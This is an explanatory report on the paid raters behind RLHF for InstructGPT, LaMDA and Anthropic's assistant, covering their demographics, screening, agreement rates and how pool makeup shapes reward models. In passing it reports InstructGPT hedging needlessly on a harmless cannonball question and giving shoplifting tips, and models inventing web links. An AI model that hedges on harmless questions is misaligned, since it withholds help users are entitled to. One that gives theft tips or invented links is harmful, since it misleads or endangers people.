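# Who rated the answers for InstructGPT, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and Llama 2

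## How raters shape a language model, and what was published about them before 2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. It is first trained on enormous amounts of existing writing, which enables it to continue a text but does not make it helpful in conversation. RLHF supplies much of what is missing. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in early 2022, Anthropic for a chat assistant that spring, and Meta for Llama 2 in July 2023.

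OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all relied on paid workers to judge answers. In their papers, OpenAI calls these workers labelers, Anthropic calls them crowdworkers and Meta calls them annotators. This report uses "rater" for all of them and "rater pool" for everyone whose judgements went into one training dataset. A pool may have a few dozen people while the model has millions of users, which is a reason to ask who the raters were.

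### From comparisons to behaviour

The procedure behind the later chat models is easiest to see in an OpenAI project on a simpler task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. They took a post, drew two summaries of it from versions of the model or from other sources, and asked a rater which was better. The project released 64,832 of these judgements, called comparisons.

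Next they trained a reward model, which is a copy of the language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusted it until it tended to give a higher number to the summary the rater chose. Then the language model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards summaries that scored well. Raters read nothing during that last step, so their preferences affect the language model only through the scores.

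Raters' preferences do affect the model. A fairly small model trained on them wrote summaries that raters preferred 61% of the time to those written by Reddit users. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The effect can also be unwelcome. According to Stiennon and colleagues, raters in an earlier OpenAI project liked summaries that copied text straight from the source and often disagreed with the researchers, and the finished model copied heavily.

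The arithmetic of the reward model is short. For each comparison, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here r(preferred) is the reward model's score for the answer the rater chose, r(rejected) is its score for the other answer to the same prompt, and the logarithm is natural. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so σ of the score gap can serve as the estimated probability that a rater picks the chosen answer over the other. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, but if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

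The formula comes from a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that comparisons can therefore show how much better one answer is than another, but not how good either one is.

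### Six raters out of ten

Suppose a pool has ten equally active raters, and six of them prefer answer A to answer B. Write d for the score gap between A and B. The average loss is then

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

and it is smallest where σ(d) = 0.6, that is, where d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Now replace one of the four dissenters with somebody who prefers A. Seven in ten now choose A, and the best-fitting gap becomes ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A change of one person has doubled it.

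In practice, ten people rarely rate the same pair of answers. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. The six-to-four split then appears across many similar pairs, each judged by whichever rater is next, and the reward model fits the overall pattern.

What the gap does to the language model depends on how hard the last step of training pushes. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score to keep the model close to where it started:

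r(answer) − β log( p(answer) / p₀(answer) )

In this expression, p is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that scores highest on this formula multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(d/β). With β at 0.05, the value in their main runs, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 3,300, and a gap of 0.85 by about 23 million. Real training stops short of that optimum, and a real reward model has to fit thousands of other comparisons at the same time. Still, a model trained on a pool that splits six to four leans heavily towards A rather than giving it six times in ten. Changing the pool therefore matters most when it changes which answer the majority prefers. If four raters in ten prefer A, the gap is −0.41 and the model leans just as heavily towards B.

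This is why the makeup of a pool could matter. Suppose one group of people prefers A 80% of the time and another prefers it 40% of the time. An even mix of the two gives the 60% in the example, a pool drawn three quarters from the first group gives 70%, and a pool drawn wholly from the second gives 40%. If both groups prefer A 60% of the time, every mix yields a gap of 0.41. Makeup therefore matters only where groups judge differently, and most experiments on whether they do came after 2022.

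The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats comparisons as judgements made under instructions, time pressure and a cultural context, over which two reasonable people may differ. Pooling the judgements does not remove these differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that a reward model fitted to many people's choices produces one score that reflects how the developer sampled the people and combined their answers, rather than a neutral "human preference".

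The result also depends on the raters being equally active. If one of the four raters who prefer B does five times as much work as anybody else, only 6 comparisons in 14 favour A and the gap falls to −0.29. The pool still has six people for A and four for B, and a demographic survey of it would come out the same, because a survey counts each person once while the loss weights each person by the number of comparisons he or she completed.

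### Where developers find raters

A developer can hire raters itself through an online marketplace or pay a vendor to recruit and manage them. Upwork is a marketplace for freelancers, whom clients often hire by the hour. Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, offered much smaller jobs, each with its own price, often only a few cents. Amazon shut it on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). MTurk gave Masters status to workers who, according to AWS's *Selecting eligible workers*, had shown superior performance across thousands of tasks, and employers paid an extra fee to reserve a job for them. The vendor Scale AI, founded in 2016, set up the platforms Remotasks and Outlier to recruit and manage gig workers, according to The Star's *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI* (2025).

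The choice of marketplace strongly affects who is available to work as a rater. Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce*, reviewed a decade of surveys of MTurk and found that Americans and Indians made up over 80% of its workers, who tended to be young and well educated. They attributed the dominance of these two countries to payment, because people in most other countries could take their earnings only as Amazon gift cards. On CrowdFlower, then MTurk's main rival, one earlier survey had found that fewer than 3% of workers were in the United States. Posch and colleagues' own survey of CrowdFlower, with 11,946 usable responses from ten countries, found large differences between the countries and little change over eight months.

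Figures like these describe a marketplace, so they are much less informative about the forty or so people a laboratory selects from it, tests and keeps on. To learn about those raters, someone has to ask them.

### OpenAI's survey of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues hired their raters through Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge. They sent the raters an optional, anonymous survey, assuring them that it would not affect their jobs, and 21 people answered.

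Of the respondents, 61.9% were women and 38.1% were men. White respondents were the largest ethnic group at 42.9%, followed by Southeast Asians at 23.8%. By nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, with 5% each from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. Two thirds were under 40 and nobody was over 59. About 86% had at least an undergraduate degree.

Thirteen of the 21 respondents (61.9%) were women. The nationality figures are all multiples of 5%, which fits 20 of the 21 answering that question. That would mean nine Americans, six Filipinos and one person from each of the other five countries. Stiennon and colleagues describe their raters as varied but "more likely to be White and American", which is fair for the respondents, although neither White people nor Americans were a majority.

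It is harder to tell how well the twenty-one respondents represent the whole pool, because the paper doesn't give the pool's size. Its acknowledgements list 36 contractors by name, and the wording allows for others. If the survey went to all 36, the response rate was at most 58%. Divided evenly among 36 raters, the released comparisons come to about 1,800 each, which gives an idea of how much influence one rater could have.

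Raters' nationality and gender probably had little effect on the ratings in this project. The researchers wrote detailed instructions on what makes a good summary, ranked the qualities they wanted, and put every recruit through paid training in which some comparisons came with the researchers' own choice and the reasons for it. They kept the recruits who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the weakest performers. On one subset of the data, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% at which researchers agreed with one another. The ratings therefore partly reflect the researchers' own judgment. Even so, two raters gave different answers to 28% of the training comparisons they shared, though judging summaries leaves far less room for differences in values than judging a chatbot's answers about politics or religion.

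Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but expected trouble with tasks on which people disagree about how a model should behave. They wrote that the researchers' own labels would probably be the wrong standard for those tasks, and that members of the groups a model affects should help define good behaviour and be among the raters hired to reinforce it. OpenAI published its next survey of its raters, for InstructGPT, in March 2022.

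### Google's tables for LaMDA

Two months earlier, in January 2022, Google's *LaMDA* paper (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of conversational models and gave demographic figures for some of the people who helped create their training data.

Raters also shaped LaMDA, although Google did not train it with RLHF. They labelled individual answers instead of comparing two, and Google trained the model to predict those labels. When LaMDA replied to a user, it drafted several candidates, discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and sent the one with the best predicted quality. Google also used the predictions to select 800,000 turns of dialogue for further training. The question of who the raters were therefore applies to LaMDA too.

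An appendix to the LaMDA paper is meant to give the demographics of "each of the rater pools", but its two tables cover only safety work. The first covers the 106 volunteers (86% of whom answered the survey) and 20 crowdworkers who talked with LaMDA to produce material for labelling. The second covers the 116 people, supplied by a vendor that Google did not name, who judged whether LaMDA's answers were safe. Everyone in both groups was in the United States.

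| | Held the conversations | Judged the answers for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 37% | 46% |
| Men | 60% | 53% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 56% | 34% |
| White | 62% | 41% |
| Black or African American | 13% | 27% |
| Hispanic, Latino or Spanish origin | 14% | 15% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | not listed | 13% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 44% | 27% |

People who gave more than one ethnicity count more than once, as do volunteers who came to several sessions. The right-hand column matters more here because it covers the people whose ratings trained the safety filter. Its shares of Black and Native American raters are well above those groups' shares of the US population, which is consistent with Google's statement that it took particular care to recruit a representative range of people. There is no table for the raters who judged whether answers were sensible, specific and interesting,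 or for those who checked facts. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that their raters might not reflect LaMDA's users, and noted that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented.

Even when a pool of raters is varied, combining their votes can discard a minority's judgments. Three raters saw each answer, and it counted as safe if, for every safety rule, at least two of them found no violation. Everyone in one group might flag an answer that nobody else would. If that group makes up 13% of the pool, two or more of three randomly drawn raters will flag the answer less than 5% of the time. At 27% of the pool, the figure rises to 18%, but the answer still goes into the training data as safe about four times out of five. Finding out how often this happened would require studying who disagreed with whom, and Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that they had not examined patterns of disagreement between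 their raters.

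## March 2022: OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020. GPT-3 often failed to do what a user asked. When researchers asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 to those from the full-size GPT-3.

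The same contractors did nearly all the human work. They wrote most of the prompts for the first stage of training and the answers that GPT-3 learned to imitate. They ranked the model's answers to produce comparisons for the reward model. They also graded the finished model, so the 85% figure comes from the people whose preferences had shaped the model.

For each prompt in the ranking task, a rater saw four to nine answers. The rater scored each answer from 1 to 7, noted problems such as violent content or harmful advice, and then ranked the answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 training prompts therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI discarded ties.

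To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons. One rater's ranking of nine answers could supply all 36 comparisons for a prompt. The training loss averages over all the comparisons from a prompt, so a long ranking counts about as much as a short one, and a rater's influence depends mainly on how many prompts they handled. If 40 people shared the work equally, each handled about 830 prompts. OpenAI did not publish how equally they shared it.

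### Four tests for candidates

OpenAI found its raters through Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. According to Scale, OpenAI hired freelancers itself and Scale recruited specialists, but Ouyang and colleagues do not say how many raters came from each source. Their acknowledgements thank 39 raters by name.

The raters in OpenAI's earlier project judged only summaries, but InstructGPT's raters would see whatever OpenAI's customers had typed, which was occasionally controversial or offensive. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers, so they tested candidates in four ways.

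| Test | What the candidate did | Who set the standard | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Marked which prompts and answers were sensitive | Researchers, who had labelled the same material | 75% agreement |
| Ranking | Ordered several answers to a customer's prompt by overall quality | Researchers, who had judged the same answers | 75% agreement |
| Writing | Answered sensitive prompts that called for nuance | Researchers, who marked each answer from 1 to 7 | Average of 6 |
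| Breadth | Listed topics and groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech | The candidate | None |

"Sensitive" covered anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental and political material. The cutoffs were soft, so the researchers used their own judgement to make the final choice from anonymised results.

Ouyang and colleagues write that legal reasons prevented them from hiring contractors on demographic criteria. In the breadth test, they instead asked candidates, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" This is a weak substitute because a confident candidate may claim to recognise insults aimed at many groups without belonging to any of them, while a modest one may claim little even about their own group. The question also covers only offensive speech, though people from different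 backgrounds may differ just as much over what counts as sensible advice.

The flagging and ranking tests both measured agreement with OpenAI's researchers, who also marked the writing test by their own opinion. Selecting for agreement removes careless candidates, but it can also remove careful ones who disagree with the researchers. Suppose a ranking test contains 100 comparisons, 10 of which depend on values. Two equally careful candidates each match the researchers on 70 of the other 90. One shares the researchers' values, matches them on all 10 and scores 80%. The other disagrees on all 10 and scores 70%. A cutoff of 75% would reject the second candidate, even though both are equally good at the job.

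Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often this happened, because Ouyang and colleagues do not give the number of candidates, the pass rate or the reasons for rejections. The soft cutoff also left room for exceptions. Still, the screening makes nationality a weaker guide to these raters' judgments than it would be in a random group, because a Filipino and an American who both passed had already shown that they ranked answers much as OpenAI's researchers did.

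### Instructions from the researchers

The researchers continued to influence the raters after hiring them by training them, writing detailed instructions for each task and answering questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small because it is easier to communicate closely with a few people who do the work full-time.

OpenAI changed the raters' instructions during the project. While they were producing training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. InstructGPT learned from the data produced under the earlier instructions. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model offered tips, which the researchers attributed to the priority on helpfulness. Any rater who followed the training instructions, whatever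 their nationality, would have had reason to prefer the tips to a refusal.

InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if somebody fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from an instruction telling raters to reward epistemic humility, or openness about what one does not know. The raters may have favoured hedged answers as a result, and the reward model would then have learned to score them higher.

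To avoid a national slant in the final evaluations, the researchers reminded raters that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" is not necessarily the president of the United States. In borderline cases, raters were to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. The excerpts that Ouyang and colleagues print come from these final evaluations, so they are an imperfect guide to what raters read while making the training comparisons.

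All this makes it harder to trace InstructGPT's behaviour to its raters' backgrounds. If the model is too cautious or too compliant, the cause may be an instruction that every rater received.

### How often the raters agreed

The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues call this rate quite high for such a complex task, and note that researchers in the summary project had agreed about as often. They also cite it later as evidence that raters "disagree with each other on many examples".

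An agreement rate does not reveal where the disagreement lies. If a fraction p of the raters prefers answer A, two raters drawn at random make the same choice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.726 when p is 0.84. The published rate therefore fits a pool that splits 84 to 16 on every comparison. It fits equally well a pool that is unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the remaining 55%, because people who are evenly divided still agree half the time by chance. (Both calculations ignore ties.)

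The difference affects how much the makeup of a rater pool matters. Replacing a few raters would rarely change the majority answer if raters split 84 to 16 on every comparison, but it could change many majorities if they split evenly on more than half. OpenAI would have needed several judgments of each comparison to tell which description is closer to the truth, and it had only one for most. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated judgments could have helped them find cases where a single model is unlikely to suit all of their raters.

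### Whether other raters liked the model

OpenAI also hired held-out labelers, who judged the finished models but produced no training data. Their ratings helped check whether the models pleased people other than the 40 who had trained them. The held-out labelers came from the same vendors and did not take the screening test.

Held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who produced the training data. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the model was not simply fitted to the preferences of the people who trained it, and the result supports that conclusion. Because OpenAI had not screened the held-out labelers for agreement with its researchers, the result also suggests that InstructGPT's advantage does not depend on such screening.

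But GPT-3 was easy to beat. People of almost any background would prefer the story about the frog to three writing assignments, and two groups with opposite views on religion could both prefer InstructGPT by a wide margin. To learn whether groups want different behaviour from a model, researchers have to show them two competent answers that differ on something the groups dispute. OpenAI didn't design its test to do this, and few of its customers' prompts asked for a moral judgment.

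The held-out labelers also agreed with one another more often than the training raters did, at 77.3% (± 1.3 points). The difference is too large to be sampling error, and it is a little surprising, since the training raters had all passed tests of agreement with the same researchers and might have been expected to agree more. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain it. The held-out labelers may have judged easier comparisons or had more similar backgrounds, but we can't tell without their number or demographics.

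A further experiment tested the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues divided the training raters into five groups that had produced roughly equal amounts of data. They trained a reward model on four groups' comparisons and had it predict the choices of the fifth, then repeated the exercise with each of the other groups left out in turn. The reward models predicted 69.6% of choices by raters they had not been trained on, and 72.4% of choices by raters they had. (An appendix gives these two figures the other way round. This must be a slip, because the main text calls the result for unseen raters a small decrease.)

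The drop of 2.8 points is small, but guessing would get half the choices right, so the reward models' advantage over guessing is a more useful measure. They beat guessing by 22.4 points for familiar raters and 19.6 for unfamiliar ones, which means they lost about an eighth of their advantage with new people. That loss could reflect cultural differences, but it could just as well reflect individual tastes, such as whether a rater prefers short or long answers.

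The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Suppose half of the raters are American and half Filipino, and they disagree about some kind of prompt. If each of the five groups contains people of both nationalities, the reward model is trained and tested on both, so its accuracy barely falls even if they disagree strongly. Training a reward model only on Americans' choices and testing it on Filipinos' would reveal the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues report no such experiment, and they could not have used their demographic survey to set one up, because the answers were anonymous.

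Both tests relied on people OpenAI could reach through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that reward models can generalise to raters "drawn from the same set as the training labelers", and call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

### Nineteen answers to a survey

OpenAI sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people replied. If it went to 40 people, the response rate was about 48%. Ouyang and colleagues report the results as percentages, but with so few respondents these can be converted back to numbers of people. Each person is 5.3% of the 19, so 26.3% is five people.

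| Question | Published percentages | Probable number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male 50.0%, female 44.4%, nonbinary or other 5.6% | 9, 8 and 1 |
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% | 4, 4 and 3 |
| Nationality, continued | Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean, 5% each | 1 each |
| Ethnicity | Southeast Asian 52.6%, White 31.6%, Latinx 15.8%, Black 10.5%, East Asian 5.3% | 10, 6, 3, 2 and 1 |
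| Age | 18 to 24: 26.3%, 25 to 34: 47.4%, 35 to 44: 10.5%, 45 to 54: 10.5%, 55 to 64: 5.3% | 5, 9, 2, 2 and 1 |
| Highest education | High school 10.5%, undergraduate degree 52.6%, master's degree 36.8% | 2, 10 and 7 |

The numbers of people are inferred from the percentages. Those for age, education and ethnicity are nearly certain, because every percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 19. The gender percentages fit 18 answers exactly but cannot come from 19, because half of 19 is not a whole number.

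The nationality percentages seem to be based on 18 people rather than 19. Four people out of 18 are 22.2% and three are 16.7%, which round to the published 22% and 17%, while out of 19 they would be 21% and 16%. The seven 5% entries fit less well, because one person out of 18 is 5.6%, which should round to 6%, but the counts do add up to 18 (4 + 4 + 3 + 7). It seems that one respondent skipped the nationality question and that one, perhaps the same person, skipped the gender question.

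Of the 19 respondents, 14 were under 35 and 17 had a university degree. There were about as many men as women.

Ouyang and colleagues also write that their raters mostly come from the United States or Southeast Asia, but the survey does not support this. Three of the 18 people were American and four were Filipino, which is 39% in total. Adding the four Bangladeshis raises the share to 61%, but Bangladesh is in South Asia.

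The answers on ethnicity suggest how the mistake arose. Ten respondents chose "Southeast Asian", although only four were Filipino and no other nationality in the results is Southeast Asian. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so the four Bangladeshis and the Indian most likely picked the nearest label. Together with the Filipinos, they would account for nine of the ten. The tenth could be the person who gave no nationality, or someone of Asian ancestry from another country. Respondents could choose more than one ethnicity, and the 19 of them made 22 choices, so the percentages add up to 116%.

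Elsewhere in the paper, Ouyang and colleagues describe the raters as mostly English-speaking people *living* in the United States or Southeast Asia. That might be correct even if the statement about origins is not, because people can live outside their home country and OpenAI may have known where its contractors were. OpenAI published no figures on where they lived.

OpenAI also published nothing about the raters' politics, religion or first language, which may well affect a person's judgment on contested subjects more than age or education does. It reported the results for each question separately, so readers cannot tell, for example, how old the American respondents were.

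Nine of the 20 people who apparently gave a nationality in OpenAI's 2020 survey were American, compared with three of 18 in the InstructGPT survey. The fall may not mean that OpenAI had started to recruit more widely. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 6% of the time, and in both surveys the raters chose whether to respond.

OpenAI also asked about the job itself. All 19 respondents were glad to have done it, and 17 thought the pay was fair, while the other two were neutral on pay. In a checklist attached to the conference version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" on whether they had included the hourly wage and the total spent on paying participants. They also answered "No" on whether they had described potential risks to participants and any approval by an ethics board.

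### What the missing answers could change

More than half of the raters are missing from these results. If the pool had 40 people and 18 gave a nationality, 22 did not. Perhaps none of those 22 was American, in which case the pool had three Americans. Perhaps all of them were, in which case it had 25. In general, if a people in a pool of N are known to belong to a group and m people are missing, the group's share of the pool lies between

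a/N and (a + m)/N

The table applies this to several groups, assuming a pool of 40 and the numbers of people worked out above.

| Group | Known members | Missing answers | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 3 | 22 | 7.5% | 62.5% |
| Filipino | 4 | 22 | 10% | 65% |
| Bangladeshi | 4 | 22 | 10% | 65% |
| Women | 8 | 22 | 20% | 75% |
| Under 35 | 14 | 21 | 35% | 87.5% |
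| University degree | 17 | 21 | 42.5% | 95% |

The ends of these ranges are improbable, but narrowing them requires an assumption about the people who did not answer. The usual assumption is that the respondents are a random sample of the pool. In that case, 15 Americans in a pool of 40 would be hard to reconcile with the survey, because a random 18 people would include three or fewer of them only 1.5% of the time. Even under this generous assumption, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 Americans to 14, or from 7.5% to 35% of the pool.

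The assumption is generous, because people chose whether to answer, and that choice could easily be related to nationality. For instance, freelancers whom OpenAI had hired directly might have been more willing to help the researchers than people who worked through Scale AI, and the two groups may have come from different countries.

InstructGPT's raters included people of at least ten nationalities, among them at least four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis and three Americans. At least 14 of the raters were under 35. Because 22 raters gave no nationality, any claim that most or only a few of the whole pool were American is a guess.

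### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues devote a section of their paper to the question of whom InstructGPT was aligned to. They use "align" to mean making a model act in accordance with people's intentions. They argue that InstructGPT learned the preferences of particular people doing a paid job under particular instructions, rather than "human preferences" in general. Their answer covers the raters, the researchers and OpenAI's customers.

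The raters wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's identity, beliefs, culture and personal history may affect judgments that involve values, and that their raters were "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the model or be affected by it. For example, the raters mainly spoke English, and at least 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI generally told raters to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, although some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak.

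Ouyang and colleagues shaped the model through the instructions and the chat room, and they say they were aligning it to their own preferences and so, by proxy, to OpenAI's. The screening test, which they don't mention at this point, also shaped the model, because they used it to choose whose judgments would count. They also say that the exact effect of different instructions on the data and the finished model needs more study. Until somebody measures it, nobody can say how much of InstructGPT's behaviour came from the raters and how much from the people who directed them.

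OpenAI's customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, and all of the prompts used in the reinforcement learning that followed. They sent about five prompts each on average, which implies that roughly 5,000 customers contributed to the reward model's data, far more than the number of raters. But customers had no say in which answer was better. Raters judged that by working out what the customer wanted from the text of the prompt, without knowing where the answer would appear.

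What customers want may also differ from what is good for their users. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible. OpenAI's customers were also not typical of everyone who might use a language model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list whose first members were its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's social and professional networks.

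Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They set out to show that their method can align a model with a specific group of people for a specific use. They argue that no model could satisfy everybody at once, or make compromises that everybody would endorse. One option they suggest is to train models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, though they warn that a model built for one group may still affect everyone else.

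OpenAI's researchers also suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, a developer might give more weight to the preferences of raters from that group. Suppose that 4 raters in a pool of 40 belong to the group and all prefer answer B, while the other 36 prefer A. With equal weights, B gets 10% of the vote. If each of the four counts ten times, B gets 40 votes out of 76, and the reward model learns to score it higher. This would require judgments from several raters on the same answers and a record of which raters belong to which group, and OpenAI had neither for most of InstructGPT's data. In a project run like this one, the researchers would also have to decide how much extra weight to give those raters.

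## April to September 2022: Anthropic's MTurk and Upwork crowdworkers

In April 2022, a month after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how paid raters held conversations with a language model and chose between its answers. Some raters asked the model for help, and others tried to make it misbehave.

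Anthropic looked for raters who wrote well, whereas OpenAI had picked raters who agreed with its researchers. Anthropic also left its raters largely free to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Their opinions could therefore affect the model more, which makes it more important to know who they were.

### Hiring people for their conversation

Anthropic started on MTurk by inviting workers with Masters status who lived in the United States. It also tried MTurk's general and international workers, but its researchers, Bai and colleagues, thought their data was of considerably lower quality. They based this on spot checks and did not study it systematically, so they had fairly thin evidence for relying on workers in the United States.

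Roughly 20 of the invited workers produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers evaluated only those people. They judged the workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not measure whether the workers chose the same answers as the researchers would have. Anthropic put the good ones on a list of "select" workers, whom it employed for the rest of the project, and banned a small number of people for very poor work. The procedure favoured people with plenty of time for MTurk, because a careful worker who completed only a few conversations was never evaluated.

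Reading conversations was easier than checking labels. Bai and colleagues also conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting discussions would be better judges of the model's answers. This may be right, but nobody has shown it, and one of their own results fits poorly with it. They had raters review one another's conversations, and considered using each person's performance as a reviewer to estimate the quality of that person's own conversations. The estimates agreed poorly with the researchers' spot checks. If good writing and good judgment were closely related, the two should have matched better. But the researchers also had little faith in their measures of how well people reviewed. Raters who discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two answers on such topics.

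Anthropic hired more raters on Upwork after similarly light vetting. It paid them by the hour, which made it easier to reward careful conversations than on MTurk, where payment by the task rewarded speed. The select workers eventually numbered about 30, roughly half from each marketplace. Anthropic regularly sent them its high-priority tasks and talked to them every day on Slack, a workplace chat service, where they discussed difficult cases. A larger group of general workers, all from MTurk, mainly received red-teaming tasks, in which they tried to make the model produce harmful answers.

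The select group was split about evenly between MTurk and Upwork workers, but the MTurk workers usually made 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. The average MTurk worker in the group therefore made between four and six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker.

The passages on recruitment describe only the MTurk workers as US-based. Bai and colleagues do refer elsewhere to "US-based crowdworkers" without distinguishing between marketplaces. Researchers had asked the assistant whether two men should be allowed to marry, and it replied with US law and American public opinion. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably because US-based crowdworkers had trained it in English. (The model had also read a great deal of English text before any rater saw it, so the American slant may be older than the ratings.)

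Anthropic's next paper on its raters, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), describes all 324 members of the red team as US-based. Seventeen of them came from Upwork. Anthropic had only about 15 Upwork workers in its select group, so many of the 17 were probably the same people. The Upwork raters therefore very likely lived in the United States, though neither paper says this about the select group specifically.

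### Choosing the better answer, or the worse one

In the helpfulness task, a rater could ask the model to do anything involving text, such as answering a question or editing a letter. At each turn the model gave two answers, and the rater chose the more helpful and honest one, which then became part of the conversation. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The red-teaming task worked the same way, except that raters chose the *more harmful* answer.

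Anthropic collected the comparisons in three stages, using better models as the project went on.

| Stage | What answered the raters | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model choosing the best of several drafts, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |
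| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The 162,000 comparisons come from about 40,000 conversations. Raters could also indicate how strongly they preferred an answer. Anthropic left out comparisons marked with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight.

Anthropic's raters wrote the human side of every conversation, whereas OpenAI's customers had written most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. The backgrounds of Anthropic's raters could therefore affect which subjects came up as well as which answers they preferred. If no rater asked about Ramadan or rural land disputes, for example, the reward model's training data contained no comparisons about them.

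Raters had some guidance on judging helpfulness. The longer instructions told them to ask whether an answer was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, and to watch for invented facts. In one example, somebody asks the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, and the model answers $317. The instructions call this terrible because the model could not have known the price. They also say the assistant should politely refuse to help with anything highly inappropriate, but they leave raters to decide what is inappropriate.

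Anthropic warned the raters that the model made up web addresses, but they still often preferred answers with links that did not work.

Anthropic did not define "harmful" for red-teaming. Ganguli and colleagues described harm as complex and subjective, and relied on each red-teamer to decide which of two answers was worse. Anthropic reversed these choices for training, so the reward model learned to give a higher score to the answer the red-teamer had not chosen, even though that answer might also have been bad. For example, if one answer gave a complete plan for robbing a bank and the other gave half a plan, training raised the score of the half-plan relative to the complete one.

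The conversation then continued from the worse answer, so the data rarely included a good response to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues say that the model therefore learned to avoid such requests rather than handle them well, as a "hostage negotiator" would. They advised other developers to have raters choose the better answer instead. Raters with quite different backgrounds would have produced much the same gap in the data, because the task's design caused it.

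### Researchers and raters agreed 63% of the time

Anthropic did not use agreement to select its raters, but it later measured how often they agreed with its researchers. On about 320 comparisons, the two groups chose the same answer about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with OpenAI's two projects.

The comparison with the summary project is fair, because Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often raters agreed with researchers, and found 77% agreement. Agreement was 13 points above chance for Anthropic's raters and 27 points above chance for OpenAI's. The comparison with InstructGPT is less useful, because Ouyang and colleagues' figure of about 73% measures how often raters agreed with one another.

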